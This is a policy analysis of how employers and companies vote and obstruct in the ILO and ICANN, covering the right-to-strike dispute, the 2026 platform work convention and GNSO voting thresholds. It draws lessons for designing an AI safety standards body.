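The government's own vote did not predict ratification either, although governments usually decide whether to propose it. Other factors mattered more. When a convention updated an older one, countries that had ratified the older one ratified the new one about five times as fast as those that had not. Democracies ratified about 40 per cent faster than other states. Conventions also differed for unmeasured reasons. One that was a standard deviation easier to ratify than average was ratified 2.3 times as fast, although the estimate from conventional methods was only 1.3 times. Because conventions differ this much, a comparison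 of two hand-picked treaties is weak evidence of what affects ratification.

The study has two limits that matter for whether developers should have a vote. It is better at detecting the effect of one country's employers objecting to a treaty than the effect of employers everywhere disliking it, because the adjustment for each convention may absorb part of the second effect. It also cannot measure concessions that employers won before the final vote. If these made a treaty easier to ratify, the same adjustment could absorb that effect too.

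Studies of richer countries attribute ratification more to governments than to employers. *The ratification of ILO conventions* (Boockmann, 2001) found that ratification by industrialised countries depended on domestic politics, such as the government's preferences and the strength of left-wing parties in parliament, while in developing countries the economic cost of ratifying mattered. It found no sign of outside pressure in either group, and a clear downward trend in ratification among industrialised members. *Partisan politics and treaty ratification* (Boockmann, 2006), which covered industrialised democracies from 1960 to 1996, also found that the preferences of governing parties had a very large influence.

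In *The Adoption of International Labor Standards Conventions*, Chau and Kanbur (2001) found that the pattern of ratification of the ILO's core conventions varied between conventions and between developing and developed countries. A country's legal system explained ratification, but its income per head did not. They also found some evidence that countries follow their peers in ratifying, an idea that Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi later tested in a different way.

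Employers can also lobby against ratification at home, as some did with the ILO's first convention, adopted in 1919 to limit working hours in industry. Five countries ratified it within three years, and then progress stalled. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi describe how employers opposed it in Britain and fought the eight-hour day particularly hard in Germany. But there were other obstacles too. A powerful British railway union opposed the convention, and governments hesitated to ratify before their economic competitors did. Socialist parties held office in Britain, Germany and Scandinavia during those years without ratifying it. Employers could also have lobbied their governments in the same way without a vote in Geneva.

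### Whether ratification changes practice

Even a treaty that every state has ratified may change little. Peksen and Blanton (2017), in *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights*, studied seven of the fundamental conventions, the group that includes No. 182, from 1981 to 2011. They found that countries that had ratified them showed less respect for workers' rights than those that had not. They modelled ratification alongside workers' rights because states that ratify may already differ from the rest.

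In their interpretation, an empty promise can be worse than none. A government could, for example, ratify to deflect criticism and then feel less pressure to reform. But governments with poor records may have more reason to ratify, and a statistical model can only partly correct for this. The finding also concerns respect for workers' rights in general, so it does not show that the child labour treaty failed to reduce child labour.

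Other research disagrees. Strang and Chang (1993) and Rodrik (1996) linked ratification to later increases in wages or welfare provision. Helfer (2006) argued that ratification has no effect of its own, because states ratify the conventions that their laws already satisfy. Koliev, Sommerer and Tallberg (2021) found that reporting and public criticism by the ILO were associated with greater respect for labour rights, which suggests that follow-up matters more than ratification itself.

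These studies do not compare treaties that employers supported with treaties they opposed, so they cannot show whether voting made employers more willing to comply. The ILO is also a poor place to look for that effect, because a national federation casts the vote, a government ratifies the treaty, and a company that may not even belong to the federation has to change how it treats its staff. A frontier developer that voted on a testing standard would have to carry out the tests itself, so a feeling of having consented might influence its behaviour more directly, though the ILO offers no evidence of this.

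### How the ILO checks, and where employers sit

States that ratify a convention must report regularly on how they apply it. Boockmann describes a committee of 20 legal experts who read these reports and, when a state falls short, can publish an observation, which carries no fine. The experts usually have to repeat their observations to the same state, which suggests that governments are slow to correct problems even after the ILO has named them.

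States that do not ratify a new convention must still put it before their national legislature, normally within 12 months, and report from time to time on what prevents ratification. By the ILO's count in 1977, fewer than half of them fully met the deadline.

Employers take part in this supervision at several points. They hold 14 of the 56 seats on the Governing Body, which appoints the experts, and they sit with governments and unions on the conference committee that supervises how states apply conventions. Employers' organisations, like unions, can also make a formal complaint that a state is not observing a convention it has ratified. For child labour, Article 5 of No. 182 also requires governments to consult employers' organisations and unions before they set up or choose the bodies that monitor the treaty within each country.

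This gives employers a say over treaties they opposed as well as those they supported. They can use it to press a government that lets their competitors break the rules, or to resist a strict reading of a rule that costs them money. On the right to strike, they have even disputed the experts' authority to interpret the convention.

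## The right-to-strike dispute, 1989 to 2026: employers contest an adopted rule

Employers at the ILO have disputed for more than three decades whether Convention No. 87, a treaty adopted in 1948, protects a right to strike. The convention protects the right of workers and employers to form organisations of their own choosing. It does not mention strikes, but the ILO's legal experts came to read a right to strike into it. In 2012 the dispute stopped the ILO's annual review of countries that break its treaties. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, sided with the experts in May 2026.

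### How the experts found a right to strike

Article 3 of the convention lets unions and employers' organisations organise their "activities" and formulate their "programmes". Article 10 defines such organisations as ones that further and defend their members' interests. In 1959 the Committee of Experts, the jurists who read governments' reports, wrote that a ban on strikes might conflict with the convention. By 1992 they had concluded that Article 3 includes the right to strike. The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) describes how their position gradually became firmer. It also notes that the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association, a third of whose members come from the employers' group, linked strikes to Article 3 in 1977.

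The ILO secretariat's history of the dispute, *Action to be taken on the request of the Workers’ group* (2023), records that an employers' spokesman said as early as 1953 that no international instrument regulated the right to strike. Employers began to object regularly in 1989, when a Swedish delegate argued that only the International Court of Justice could interpret a convention authoritatively. In 1990 employers rejected the experts' claim that their readings stood unless the Court contradicted them, and said that the issue directly affected employers' interests.

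Employers contested both what the convention meant and who could decide its meaning. They complained that the experts had derived a detailed code of strike law from a text that never mentions strikes, and had found restrictions on strikes incompatible with the convention in 90 to 98 per cent of the cases they examined. Some governments had similar doubts. In 1986 East Germany called the right to strike the experts' "personal interpretation", and in 1991 the Nordic governments suggested that the experts went too far in expecting governments that disagreed with them to go to the Court.

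### Why the 2012 review collapsed

Employers, governments and unions sit together on the Committee on the Application of Standards, which discusses some of the countries that the experts have criticised at each annual conference. In 2012 the employers' group refused to take up cases on Convention No. 87 that relied on the experts' view of strikes, and the workers' group would not accept a list of countries on those terms. For the first time since its creation, the committee discussed no countries, including any whose case had nothing to do with strikes.

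The committee could not work without the employers because, in practice, the employers' and workers' groups had to agree on the list of cases, and disagreement between them could also prevent conclusions about a country. Conference committees can normally decide by majority, so governments and workers might have tried to adopt a list without the employers. But the committee cannot impose fines, and its criticism matters largely because employers and unions make it together. A government could easily have ignored a conclusion that one of the groups rejected.

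Workers had the same power to refuse, but stopping the committee's work hurt them more. Unions rely on the committee to put pressure on governments that restrict organising, while many employers do not need that pressure. Even when two groups have equal formal powers, the one that prefers less supervision loses little when supervision stops.

### Three years of compromises

Employers asked the experts to print a disclaimer in their reports. The experts refused, saying that it would interfere with their independence. In late 2013 they added a standing paragraph of their own, in which they describe their opinions as non-binding but also say that they must determine the "legal scope, content and meaning" of conventions. The Governing Body welcomed the paragraph by consensus.

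The standards committee resumed its work in 2013, but its conclusions on Convention No. 87 included a note that it had not addressed the right to strike because employers did not agree that the convention recognised one. In 2014 the committee reached no conclusions in 19 cases because of the dispute.

A meeting in February 2015 allowed the committee to resume its work. Employers and unions declared jointly that the ILO's members recognised a right to take industrial action, without settling whether Convention No. 87 protected it. Governments went further and linked the right to strike to freedom of association, but added that the right was not absolute and that national rules set its scope. The Governing Body then shelved a proposal to refer the dispute to the Court. After that, the committee's conclusions almost always left out strikes.

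The experts kept commenting on strike laws, and in 2023 an ILO commission of inquiry on Myanmar treated the right to strike as protected. But for just over a decade, unions could not get the committee to jointly criticize a government over its strike laws, as it had before.

The resulting harm to workers is hard to estimate. The International Trade Union Confederation counted 131 countries that restricted or banned strikes in 2025, 87 per cent of those it surveyed. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), which reports the figure, calls it the highest since the count began. But governments have many reasons to restrict strikes, so the figure does not show that the committee's silence encouraged them.

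### The vote to go to court

Since 1919, the ILO constitution has provided for referring disputes over a convention to an international court. It also permits an internal tribunal for quicker rulings. The standards committee discussed that option in 1993, but the ILO did not use it in the strike dispute. In July 2023 the workers' group asked the Governing Body to send the dispute to the Court, and 36 governments backed the request.

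Employers first objected on procedural grounds, arguing that a screening group with members from all three sides had to clear the item before the Governing Body could discuss it. The secretariat replied that neither the screening group nor the Governing Body's officers could block a procedure laid down in the constitution. Any sixteen members of the Governing Body can force a special meeting, as can any twelve members of either the workers' or the employers' group. All fourteen worker members signed a request for one. The employers then used the same rule to demand a meeting on their own proposal, a protocol to Convention No. 87 that would define the scope and limits of the right to strike.

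On 10 November 2023 the Governing Body voted for referral by 33 to 21, with two abstentions, according to the ILO's *Introductory Note* (2023). The next day it declined to put the employers' proposal on the 2024 conference agenda. If all 14 worker members voted for referral and all 14 employer members voted against, the 28 government members split 19 to 7 in favour, with two abstaining. Referral won 61 per cent of the votes cast. A two-thirds rule would have required 36 votes, so the employers and seven governments would have blocked it.

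The workers had originally proposed asking the Court whether the convention protects the right to strike, and whether the experts were competent to find such a right and specify its limits. The second question was removed from the draft before the vote. *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue to Define the Scope*, a statement by the International Organisation of Employers (IOE), nonetheless described the vote as being about whether the experts' guidance could be the only legitimate ILO guidance on strikes, which the Governing Body did not ask the Court.

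### How the Court reasoned

The Court invited six international organisations, including the main employers' and unions' federations, to make submissions. One participant argued that the Court should decline the case because a ruling would settle a dispute between employers and workers without their consent and endanger dialogue within the ILO. The Court replied that long efforts at dialogue had already failed, and that the ILO's rules did not require its members to exhaust internal procedures first.

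It then applied the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies how to interpret treaties, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The Court thought "activities" in the labour convention was broad enough to include strikes, since workers strike to defend the interests that Article 10 mentions. It also thought that a treaty's silence on a subject does not by itself exclude that subject. The labour convention lets governments decide how far its guarantees apply to the army and police, and requires organisations to respect national law, but it has no exception for strikes.

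Next the Court asked whether governments' later conduct showed that they all agreed on this reading. The conduct did not show this, because some governments had clearly opposed the experts' view, though most had accepted it. The employers' protests could not count at this step, because only states are parties to the convention. Employers could vote on the convention's text in 1948 and obstruct its supervision in 2012, but their disagreement had no comparable legal weight in interpreting it.

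The Court found more support in two 1966 UN human rights treaties. One expressly protects the right to strike, and the UN committee that monitors the other has long interpreted freedom of association to include that right. Nearly every state bound by Convention No. 87 has joined both treaties. Only the Comoros, Cuba, Kiribati and Saint Lucia have joined neither, and the Court found no sign that any of the four rejected the right. It took this overlap as evidence of a common understanding.

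Finally, the Court checked its answer against other material, including the drafting records, which were the employers' best evidence. In 1948 the ILO's secretariat wrote that several governments had stressed, "justifiably it would appear", that the convention concerned freedom of association and not strikes. The Court discounted this because the secretariat had asked governments only about strikes by public officials. It called the records inconclusive and gave "great weight" to the ILO's supervisory bodies, which had agreed for decades that the convention covers strikes.

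Some participants had asked the Court to give the drafting records more weight than usual, because employers, workers and governments had negotiated the text together. The Court refused. Parties that vote on a rule may therefore lose the benefit of an understanding reached during negotiations unless they write it into the text.

Ten judges supported the conclusion and four dissented: Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Hmoud. The dissenters thought the words "activities" and "programmes" did not require the majority's reading, according to *The Right to Strike*, an analysis by the Brazilian think tank CEBRI. They also objected to the use of the two UN treaties, which do not bind every party to Convention No. 87. One of those treaties lists the right to strike separately from the right to form unions, which suggested to them that the right to form unions does not include the right to strike. Tomka thought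 the convention protected the formation, autonomy and internal administration of organisations, and Xue called the ruling "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation", as UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* reports.

The dissenters have a point about the UN treaties, since a government can accept a right to strike in one treaty and still deny that another contains it. Switzerland and Costa Rica, for example, had no reservation on the right to strike under the UN treaty that names it, yet both argued before the Court that Convention No. 87 did not cover strikes. The majority found a common understanding across the UN treaties soon after finding that governments' conduct under the convention showed no agreement. *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?* (Pradhan, 2026) accepts the outcome but questions the Court's treatment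 of state consent. The argument from the convention's wording and purpose seems stronger, and it doesn't depend on the UN treaties.

### What the ruling left open

The Court said it was not determining the right's content, scope or conditions. For example, it did not decide whether nurses or civil servants may strike, or how much notice a union must give. It also declined to add back the question about the experts' competence, because the Governing Body had deliberately left it out.

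The Court found the supervisory bodies' readings persuasive on one question and added that it had no obligation to follow them. The labour lawyer Jeffrey Vogt therefore overstates the ruling in *The ICJ Upholds a Right to Strike Under Convention No. 87* when he claims that it affirms the experts' competence to interpret conventions and comprehensively rejects the employers' view that the experts exceeded their mandate. Employers can still argue that the experts have no authority to write detailed rules on strikes, although that argument is weaker now that the Court has endorsed the experts' premise that the convention protects a right to strike.

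Unions welcomed the opinion. The International Trade Union Confederation said it restored legal certainty and credibility to the system (Raja, 2026, *In landmark opinion, ICJ upholds right to strike under ILO convention*). On the employers' side, the law firm Littler restated the long-held position that strikes should be governed by each country's own law and practice, and warned that American companies might also face pressure to follow ILO norms (*International Court of Justice Recognizes Right to Strike*).

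The standards committee did not break down again. According to the Irish union federation ICTU, it met in June 2026, weeks after the opinion, and reviewed how countries apply ILO standards. In its closing statement, *ILC114* (2026), the European Union thanked the committee's vice-chairs for their constructive spirit. The Governing Body was due to consider its response to the opinion in November 2026. The advisory opinion is not formally binding, although the ILO constitution provides for referring disputes to the Court "for decision".

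### Lessons for an appeal route

There is a good case that employers obstructed the system. They had said since 1989 that only the Court could settle what a convention means, but they opposed asking it in 2014 and again in 2023. The delay suited them because the standards committee stayed silent on strikes. They preferred a new protocol, which would have sent the question to the conference, where they vote. If the conference had failed to agree, the committee would have remained silent. Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* argues that employers objected so loudly and repeatedly that they could present the ILO as divided, which weakened a reading that had stood for decades.

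Yet the objection itself was reasonable. The convention does not mention strikes, and four of fourteen judges and some governments, such as Japan's, agreed with the employers' reading. A panel that no government or employer could outvote had turned a tentative remark into detailed guidance. Employers also argued for negotiation because they doubted that a court could produce a workable answer when countries' labour laws differ so much, and the Court did leave the details open.

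Both accounts fit the evidence because objecting to an interpretation and stopping the review of governments are separate acts. An appeal process should protect the right to object without letting objectors stop reviews. Suppose an AI safety standard requires an independent tester, and a technical panel decides that a company part-owned by the developer does not qualify. The developer should be able to appeal to judges who did not make the original decision. But the panel's interpretation should apply during the appeal, and developers should have no say over which companies the body reviews. Developers would have a stronger motive to stall than the ILO's employers had, because an AI body would review the developers themselves, while the ILO reviews governments.

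If the panel is wrong, a developer may delay a release or pay for a second test unnecessarily, so the appeal has to be fast. The ILO took eleven years after the breakdown to ask the Court about the right to strike, and the Court took another thirty months to answer. A standing tribunal with a deadline would suit AI better. A small number of members on any side should be able to start a case without winning a vote, because a two-thirds requirement would have kept the strike question out of court in 2023. The body's charter should also state who interprets its standards day to day. The ILO argued about this for decades and then left it out of its question to the Court.

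Before the May 2026 ruling, employers could keep strikes out of the committee's conclusions by withholding their agreement. If they now want a protocol that narrows the right, they will need two-thirds of the votes cast at the conference, and governments would then have to ratify it.

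## The platform work convention of 2026: a text agreed between employers and unions

In June 2026, weeks after the Court's opinion on strikes, employers and unions at the ILO agreed on the text of a new treaty and presented it to governments the day before the final vote. Convention No. 193 covers platform work, in which a company uses an app or website to organise paid jobs such as deliveries, taxi rides, care or data labelling. It comes closer to AI regulation than any other ILO treaty because it governs how technology companies use automated systems to assign work, set pay and end workers' access to the platform. Its negotiation also showed that giving private groups votes risks letting them settle a rule before the governments that must carry it out have properly discussed it.

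### How employers lost the first vote

Employers resisted the treaty from the start. Vogt, who writes from the union side, reports that an ILO expert meeting on platform work in October 2022 ended without conclusions after strong employer opposition and a late-night walkout. In 2023 the Governing Body put a new standard on the conference agenda over the employers' objections.

In June 2025, the conference committee on platform work voted 1,480 to 1,064 for a binding convention accompanied by a non-binding recommendation, according to *Is This a Giant Leap in the Making?* (2025), a report by CICOPA, an international organisation of cooperatives. The totals exceed the attendance because committee votes are weighted to give the three groups equal power. Employers had argued that the ILO should guide national laws rather than legislate. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that some governments,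 including those of Switzerland, India and the United States, also opposed a binding treaty.

If unions all voted in favour and employers all voted against, their votes cancelled out and the margin of 416 came from governments. If everyone voted, each group cast 848 votes, and governments split 632 to 216, or about three to one. That was enough in committee, but in the full conference, where governments hold half the votes, the same split would have given about 62 per cent in favour, short of the two-thirds that a treaty needs. So employers had failed to prevent work on a treaty, but they still had a good chance of blocking one they disliked.

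According to Vogt, the committee agreed on little that year beyond definitions and scope. After 26 sittings, it left 67 paragraphs of the proposed text in square brackets, to be negotiated in 2026.

### A deal made overnight

The 2026 conference therefore had less than two weeks to settle most of the treaty. Dawn's *World's first gig work treaty heads towards ILO approval* (2026) reports that the final talks lasted a full night and ended on Thursday 11 June.

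De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reports that the employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated several of the articles behind closed doors, in the presence of the committee's chair. These articles cover the responsible use of automated systems, the explanation and review of automated decisions, the closure of workers' accounts, minimum pay for the self-employed, and which country's law governs a worker's terms. De Stefano is a law professor who assisted the workers' group during the negotiations, so he is well informed but not neutral.

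Governments thus had little part in writing some of the articles that matter most to technology companies. In its closing statement, the European Union called it unacceptable to receive "an agreement from social partners" (employers and unions) "as a fait accompli" and insisted that this should set no precedent. A year earlier, the European Commission's *ILO adopts first-ever convention on biological hazards* (2025) had described the EU as central to shaping the conference's results and building consensus among governments, employers and unions.

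The voting rules made the deal possible. Once the employers' and workers' spokespersons agree and their groups follow, they have two-thirds of the weighted votes in committee, and governments cannot change the text even if they all object. Governments are stronger in the full conference, where employers and workers need the votes of about a third of the government delegates to adopt a treaty. But by then delegates can only accept or reject the whole text. The EU could therefore resent the procedure and still prefer this treaty to none, and in the same statement it welcomed the treaty's planned adoption.

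The unions' reasons for wanting a deal are less obvious. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that most governments, like the unions, called for stronger protections, and together they had the votes to carry amendments in committee. One likely reason is the two-thirds threshold, since on the 2025 figures employers and the governments sympathetic to them could have defeated the resulting text. Another is that voting on dozens of disputed paragraphs would have been slow, and if the committee had not finished, the conference would have had nothing to adopt.

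The committee ran out of time for the Recommendation, which was supposed to give governments detailed guidance on applying the treaty. Human Rights Watch and *Historic victory for platform workers*, a statement from the ITF, which represents transport unions, both cite the lack of time. *ILO Reaches Compromise on Digital Platform Work* (2026), from the World Employment Confederation, which represents employment agencies, cites the controversy in the talks. These explanations are compatible, because arguing over the convention used up the time. The regional union confederation ITUC-Asia Pacific (2026) reports that the conference asked the Governing Body to take the Recommendation further at its November 2026 session.

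Employers and unions had also struck a deal before the fishing treaty, and nobody seems to have complained, probably because they agreed on the package six months before the conference and governments then debated it in committee. In 2026 governments had about a day between the end of the talks and the final vote. They must turn the treaty into national law and pay inspectors to enforce it, so they may notice problems that neither employers nor unions have any reason to raise. Groups outside both camps can also lose out. RIPESS, a network that promotes cooperatives and the wider solidarity economy, asked for explicit recognition of worker-owned platforms, but the treaty does not mention them.

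The haste may also cause trouble later. De Stefano points out that the privately negotiated articles have a thinner negotiating history than the others, and that governments had fewer chances to put their understanding of them on record. The EU used its closing statement to record some of its own readings, declaring, for example, a "shared understanding" that the phrase about platforms that "facilitate" work refers only to people who are not employees.

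An AI standards body with more than one private group of voters could face the same problem. The body could require these groups to show governments any agreement between them several weeks before a vote. It could also give governments at least half the votes when members settle the wording, not only when they adopt the finished text.

### How the employers voted

On 12 June 2026 the conference adopted the treaty by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to RIPESS, the United States and New Zealand were the only governments that voted against it, and eleven abstained, including Britain, India, Argentina and Russia. Each government has two votes, so these governments cast at most four of the votes against and 22 of the abstentions. At least 18 employer and union delegates must therefore have voted against or abstained, and nearly all of them were probably employers, since unions had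 campaigned for the treaty. The minimum rises to 20 if Germany voted in favour, as the Reuters reporter Olivia Le Poidevin reported, rather than abstaining, as RIPESS reported.

Most employers nevertheless seem to have voted yes. ITUC-Asia Pacific reports that a majority of employers from its region did. If employers made up a quarter of the 450 delegates who voted or abstained, they numbered about 112, and as many as 94 of them supported the treaty. The 1996 vote on the home work treaty had a very different result.

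On the same assumption, if every employer had voted no and governments had voted as they did, the treaty would still have won about 73 per cent. But some governments might have voted differently without the employers' agreement. India opposed a binding treaty in 2025 but abstained in 2026. Switzerland also opposed one in 2025, but RIPESS does not list it among the governments that voted against or abstained in 2026. The employers' agreement may have swayed such governments, or they may have preferred the milder text.

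American employers and the US government took opposite sides on the treaty. The US delegate, Lorenzo Riboni, told the conference that "overly rigid rules hinder innovation". Ewa Staworzynska of the United States Council for International Business (USCIB) was the employers' lead negotiator, and USCIB (2026) announced its support for the treaty on the day of the vote.

This is weak evidence that firms accept rules more readily when they have had a vote on them. MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, an analysis from the employers' law firm Littler, consider US ratification unlikely. Supporting the treaty was therefore unlikely to create obligations for American companies at home, although those that operate abroad may have to follow it in countries that ratify.

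### What each side got

The most expensive question for platforms is whether the people who work through them are employees. Article 9 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires governments to ensure that platforms' workers are correctly classified, "guided mainly by the facts" of how they work and are paid. A contract that calls a driver self-employed therefore does not settle the driver's status if the app sets the fares, assigns the rides and penalises refusals. De Stefano notes that this principle had previously appeared only in a non-binding ILO recommendation from 2006.

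Employers in turn kept out a presumption of employment, under which a worker counts as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The EU's directive on platform work contains one. USCIB reports that the idea was "firmly rejected" in the ILO negotiations and that countries can keep their existing classification laws. A country with a narrow definition of employment can therefore keep using it, as long as it applies the definition to the facts rather than the label in the contract.

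The treaty is the ILO's first to regulate automated management. Under Article 13, platforms must tell people before they start work, as well as their representatives, whether automated systems will monitor or evaluate them or generate decisions about their work. Platforms must also disclose how far these systems affect working conditions and access to jobs. Article 15 entitles workers to a written explanation, on request, of significant decisions that harm their working arrangements and access to work. They can also ask for a review when an automated decision withholds money due to them, suspends or closes their account, or ends their engagement.

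Article 15 requires "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano and Vogt both take this to mean a person with the power to reverse an automated decision, which is a sensible reading, but the article does not state this. A platform might argue that having an employee sign off a long list of automated reviews is enough. MacDonald and colleagues report that the parties fought hard over the provisions on automated management, partly because the ILO's mandate arguably covers labour standards and not technological ones.

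Employers also got a clause in Article 24 that obliges governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. USCIB calls this protection vital. A platform could cite it when a courier asks how the app ranks couriers for the best jobs. De Stefano argues that commercial sensitivity cannot justify withholding information that workers need to use their rights under the treaty, but the treaty does not specify whether confidentiality or workers' access to information takes priority.

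Privacy International's *Joint Civil Society comments on the draft Convention supplemented by a Recommendation* (2026) quotes and criticises the draft of March 2026, so readers can see some of what changed in the final talks. Under the draft, governments were to extend minimum pay protection to the self-employed "to the extent possible and as appropriate". Privacy International thought even this too weak. The final Article 10 requires governments only to consider extending it.

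The draft banned account closures on "discriminatory or otherwise unjustified grounds", but the final Article 17 replaces "unjustified" with "unlawful". If a platform closed a self-employed courier's account over one late delivery, most people would call that unjustified, but it may be legal in many countries. De Stefano argues that "unlawful" includes breaches of general legal principles such as good faith, which would cover arbitrary closures. His argument will be stronger in countries whose courts already apply such principles to commercial contracts.

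The article on the responsible use of automated systems also seems weaker in the final text. Privacy International read the draft as requiring both governments and platforms to respect fundamental labour rights. The final Article 14 places a duty only on governments, which must take "appropriate measures" to ensure responsible use.

All three of these articles moved towards the employers' position in the closed-door talks. Human Rights Watch says employers' representatives argued throughout for more flexible and less prescriptive rules. A few governments did the same, so the shift may not be due to employers alone. Still, the unions' spokesperson had to reach agreement with the employers' spokesperson on these articles, which is fairly good evidence that the employers' vote affected the treaty's content.

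Workers did better on personal data, which Article 16 covers. De Stefano does not list this article among those from the closed-door talks. Privacy International had complained that the draft did not guarantee workers access to their data on request. The final article gives them the right to request access, correction and erasure, but it drops the draft's principle of data minimisation, under which platforms should collect no more data than they need.

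Workers may have lost more from the unfinished Recommendation than from any of these changes. Between the 2025 and 2026 drafts, the ILO's secretariat had moved several specific protections out of the convention and into the Recommendation. They included rules on safety training and protective equipment, on discrimination and harm to health from automated systems, and on the surveillance of workers' communications and union activity. When the committee failed to finish the Recommendation, these protections dropped out of the ILO's standards, at least for now, without employers having to win a vote against any of them.

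Unions also failed to get a direct safety duty on platforms. In comments on an earlier draft, the global union confederation ITUC (2025) had asked for platforms to be required to prevent accidents, whether or not the worker is an employee. Article 4 instead leaves each government to divide responsibility among public authorities, platforms, workers and others. Workers did gain a right to leave a situation they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious danger, such as a delivery route in a severe storm.

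The final text also omits ITUC's proposal for a simplified, faster procedure for amending parts of the treaty as technology changed. Such a procedure matters for any standard on fast-moving technology. Without one, a revision will probably require another convention, which each government would again have to decide whether to ratify.

Article 2 also allows a government to exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where "special problems of a substantial nature" arise, after consulting the organisations concerned. The government must report its reasons to the ILO and, where practicable, extend the treaty to the excluded groups over time. Privacy International had wanted to remove this option because platforms could exploit the gaps.

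Both sides described the treaty as a success, and both sometimes overstated what they had won. ITF, for instance, says the treaty requires compensation for expenses but doesn't mention that Article 10 guarantees it only to employees, and only according to national law and practice. The two sides already disagree about what the treaty requires on classification. Vogt argues that a government facing widespread misclassification could hardly comply without a presumption of employment or something equally effective, while USCIB regards the presumption as rejected. Vogt expects the ILO's Committee of Experts to fill such gaps, a practice employers objected to for decades over the right to strike.

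### How platform companies took part

Uber, Deliveroo and other platform companies have no votes of their own at the ILO, so they had to rely on national employers' federations and on a lead negotiator from USCIB, which represents American companies from every sector. RIPESS describes USCIB as defending the technology industry in the talks, but USCIB's statement on the treaty names no platform company.

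The platforms' interests clearly had advocates in the negotiations. *Victory! A Convention to protect platform workers has just been adopted!* (2026), by INSPIR, a network that campaigns for social protection, describes an argument that platforms should not have to respect fundamental labour rights in full because they run on automated decisions. That argument failed, since Article 3 applies those rights throughout the platform economy.

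Other businesses on the employers' side had different priorities. The World Employment Confederation, an industry body, was "reasonably satisfied" with the treaty but had wanted it to be stricter and ban charging fees to job seekers. National federations have to balance such differences before they vote, which makes it harder for one industry to control the employers' position. A body in which frontier AI developers voted for themselves would lack that check.

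Platforms do get their own role once a country applies the treaty. Before a government excludes any category of platform or worker, it must consult any organisations that represent platforms, as well as the general employers' and workers' organisations, but the final decision remains the government's.

### Ratification so far

No country appears to have ratified the treaty by early December 2026. In September, unions in Mauritius were still pressing their labour minister to ratify it, according to *Mauritius*, a report by the building workers' international federation (BWI). The EU has said only that it will analyse whether its members' laws need to change before a possible ratification.

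The treaty comes into force twelve months after the second ratification, so it cannot bind anyone before December 2027. Because it needs only two ratifications, compared with ten for the fishing treaty, even quick entry into force would be little evidence that governments widely accept it. Compliance cannot be judged yet because no government has had to apply the treaty and no platform has had to follow a law based on it. Useful evidence will come from cases such as a courier in a ratifying country asking for a person to review an automated decision that closed their account.

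## Domain registration data: how registries and registrars vote at ICANN

ICANN, the domain name body, can bind companies directly, whereas the platform work treaty binds them only after governments ratify it and write it into law. Their contracts require the registries that run endings such as .com and the registrars that sell names to follow ICANN's "consensus policies", whether or not they voted for them. If registries and registrars vote together, they can block a policy without any allies, which employers at the ILO cannot do.

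The longest-running dispute over these policies concerns the names and addresses of people who register domains. Police use this information to trace fraudulent websites and trademark owners use it to find counterfeiters, while privacy advocates want to limit who can see it. ICANN approved one policy on this information in 2016 and still had not put it into force a decade later. The companies' veto accounts for little of the delay.

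### Four votes out of twenty

ICANN's Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) makes policy for domain endings such as .com and .org, while a separate body deals with country endings such as .uk. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), the GNSO's council has twenty voting members in two houses. The Contracted Parties House has seven: three from the registries, three from the registrars, and one appointed by ICANN's nominating committee. The other house has thirteen: six for commercial users (including trademark owners and internet providers), six for non-commercial users, and one appointed by the same committee.

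The two houses count their votes separately. A policy that puts new obligations on contracted parties generally needs a "GNSO supermajority", which means either two-thirds of each house, or three-quarters of one and a majority of the other. This requires at least five votes from the contracted parties' house and nine from the other house, or four and ten, or six and seven.

Each of these combinations includes at least four contracted members, so four no votes in that house defeat a policy even if the other sixteen council members support it. The fractions are of each house's full membership, not of the votes cast, so an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. If fewer than four contracted members oppose a policy, it fails only if enough members of the other house also oppose it.

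| Contracted members opposed (of 7) | Other members who must also oppose (of 13) |
|---|---|
| 4 or more | None |
| 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 1 or none | 7 |

Registries and registrars hold six of the seven seats in their house, so together they can veto a policy with two votes to spare, but neither group can do so alone. To block a policy, the three registry members need support from the appointee, one registrar, or four members of the other house. If the registrars and the appointee side with ten of the thirteen users in the other house, they can impose a policy on registries even if all three registry members oppose it. This could matter when the two industries disagree, for example about which of them should store customers' data.

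Users can also veto a policy, but this takes seven of their thirteen votes, so neither the commercial nor the non-commercial group can do it alone. A policy can pass despite the objections of every non-commercial member if six contracted members, the six commercial members and the users' appointee support it.

All registries under contract with ICANN share three seats on the council, and all registrars share another three, so individual companies do not have votes of their own. A company and its affiliates may have no more than one employee, officer or director on the council between them. There are so few frontier AI developers that, in a house with six seats, most of the leading ones could cast their own votes.

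Starting work on a policy is much easier than adopting one. Nine of the thirteen users can open a policy process on a subject within ICANN's remit without any contracted votes, and the board can require one without a council vote. Ending a process early takes a supermajority. Registries and registrars therefore cannot keep a subject off the agenda. But the working group drafting the policy knows from the start that adoption will take four contracted votes, which probably affects what it proposes.

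### The board, governments and the limits of policy

An approved policy goes to ICANN's board, which has sixteen voting directors. The nominating committee chooses eight. The organisations for internet addresses and for country-code domains choose two each, each house of the GNSO chooses one, and the body for individual internet users chooses one. ICANN's president holds the last seat. Directors must act in ICANN's interests rather than those of the group that nominated them, and they may not vote on a matter that directly and materially affects their own finances.

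The board must adopt a policy that has a GNSO supermajority unless more than two-thirds of the directors (eleven, if all sixteen vote) find that it is not in the best interests of ICANN or its community. If the board rejects the policy, it must explain its reasons and return the policy to the council, which can insist on it or revise it. The board can stop a policy but cannot write a replacement, so the contracted parties get another chance to block any revised version.

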